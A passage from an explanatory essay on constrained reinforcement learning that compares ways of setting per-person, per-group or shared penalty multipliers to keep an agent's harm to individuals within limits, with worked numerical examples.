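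A network can also forget. The ALaM researchers warn that when the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and training on these can erase multipliers for states that are still dangerous. Dina's multiplier could therefore change while she is away, whereas a stored number would stay the same. One possible compromise is to store a correction for each person and add it to the network's prediction. A newcomer would start with the prediction alone, and the correction would grow as the system measured that person's own harm.

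### Searching for the worst-off group

Sometimes the designer can't list everyone but can describe them by attributes such as age, income or disability. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations, each defining a group. Eaton and colleagues avoid updating a separate multiplier for every group. In each round, the agent learns a policy, and a search procedure then finds the group whose requirement the agent misses by most. That group gets the whole penalty weight for the round. Over many rounds, the groups selected most often build up the largest average weights.

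The number of rounds in their guarantees grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and that logarithm is only about six times as large for a million groups as for ten. The guarantees require a fast search procedure and, when there are very many states, groups with a suitable structure, such as those defined by combinations of attributes.

The experiment was much smaller. An agent moved around a network of nodes in three groups and had to earn an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for each group. Without these requirements, the best policy was to go to a node in the richest group and stay there. The mixture of policies met all three requirements after a few rounds. Three groups are easy to list, so the result doesn't test the search on a large scale. The experiment also used a simpler version of the method, which isn't guaranteed to finish quickly.

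Searching for the worst-off person would also make measurement noise matter more. Suppose 1,000 people are all exactly at their limits and each measurement has a typical error of 0.5. The largest apparent excess is then about 1.6, and the whole penalty goes to the person whose harm was most overestimated. If the errors are larger for people the agent rarely meets, the search will select them too often, and it can't select anyone it has no data on.

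Like a cap on total harm, a group requirement also fails to protect each member individually.

### Sharing one multiplier

The simplest way to reduce noise is to let several people share a multiplier, but this can remove the individual protection the multipliers were meant to provide. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies teams of up to ten agents that must reach target positions without colliding. The paper presents its method with one multiplier for one constraint, which limits the total cost across all pairs of agents. Because only the total is limited, a single pair among the 45 in a ten-agent team could account for most of the permitted cost.

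Their multiplier updates build on consensus averaging, in which agents repeatedly average their copies of a number with other agents' copies. This works when every copy refers to the same team-wide limit, but averaging multipliers that belong to different people turns their separate limits into a cap on total harm. Suppose Ana's harm is 2 above her limit and nine neighbours are each 0.3 below theirs. The average excess is −0.07, so a shared multiplier would fall even though Ana's harm was still above her limit.

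A shared multiplier could instead respond to whoever in the group is furthest over their limit. This would protect everyone, but it would make the agent too cautious. If all ten people were exactly at their limits, a typical measurement error of 0.5 would make the largest apparent excess average about 0.8. The multiplier would then keep rising until the agent gave up permitted work.

Another option combines each person's own measurements with the group's average, giving the person's measurements more weight as they accumulate. Suppose the group's average harm is 2 units per visit, Dina suffers 5 units on her first visit, and the group's average is given the weight of nine visits. The combined estimate is 2.3, below her limit of 3, so her multiplier falls. If every later visit does her 5 units of harm, the estimate passes 3 only on her fifth visit, more than a year after the first.

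Designers can share other parts of the system more safely. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use the same two networks for every pair of agents, one to predict reward and one to predict cost, so the number of networks doesn't grow with the team. A harm critic could likewise use one network for everyone, with a description of the person as an input. Each person would still have their own limit and multiplier, and Dina's multiplier could respond to her measured harm even if the shared critic predicted it badly.
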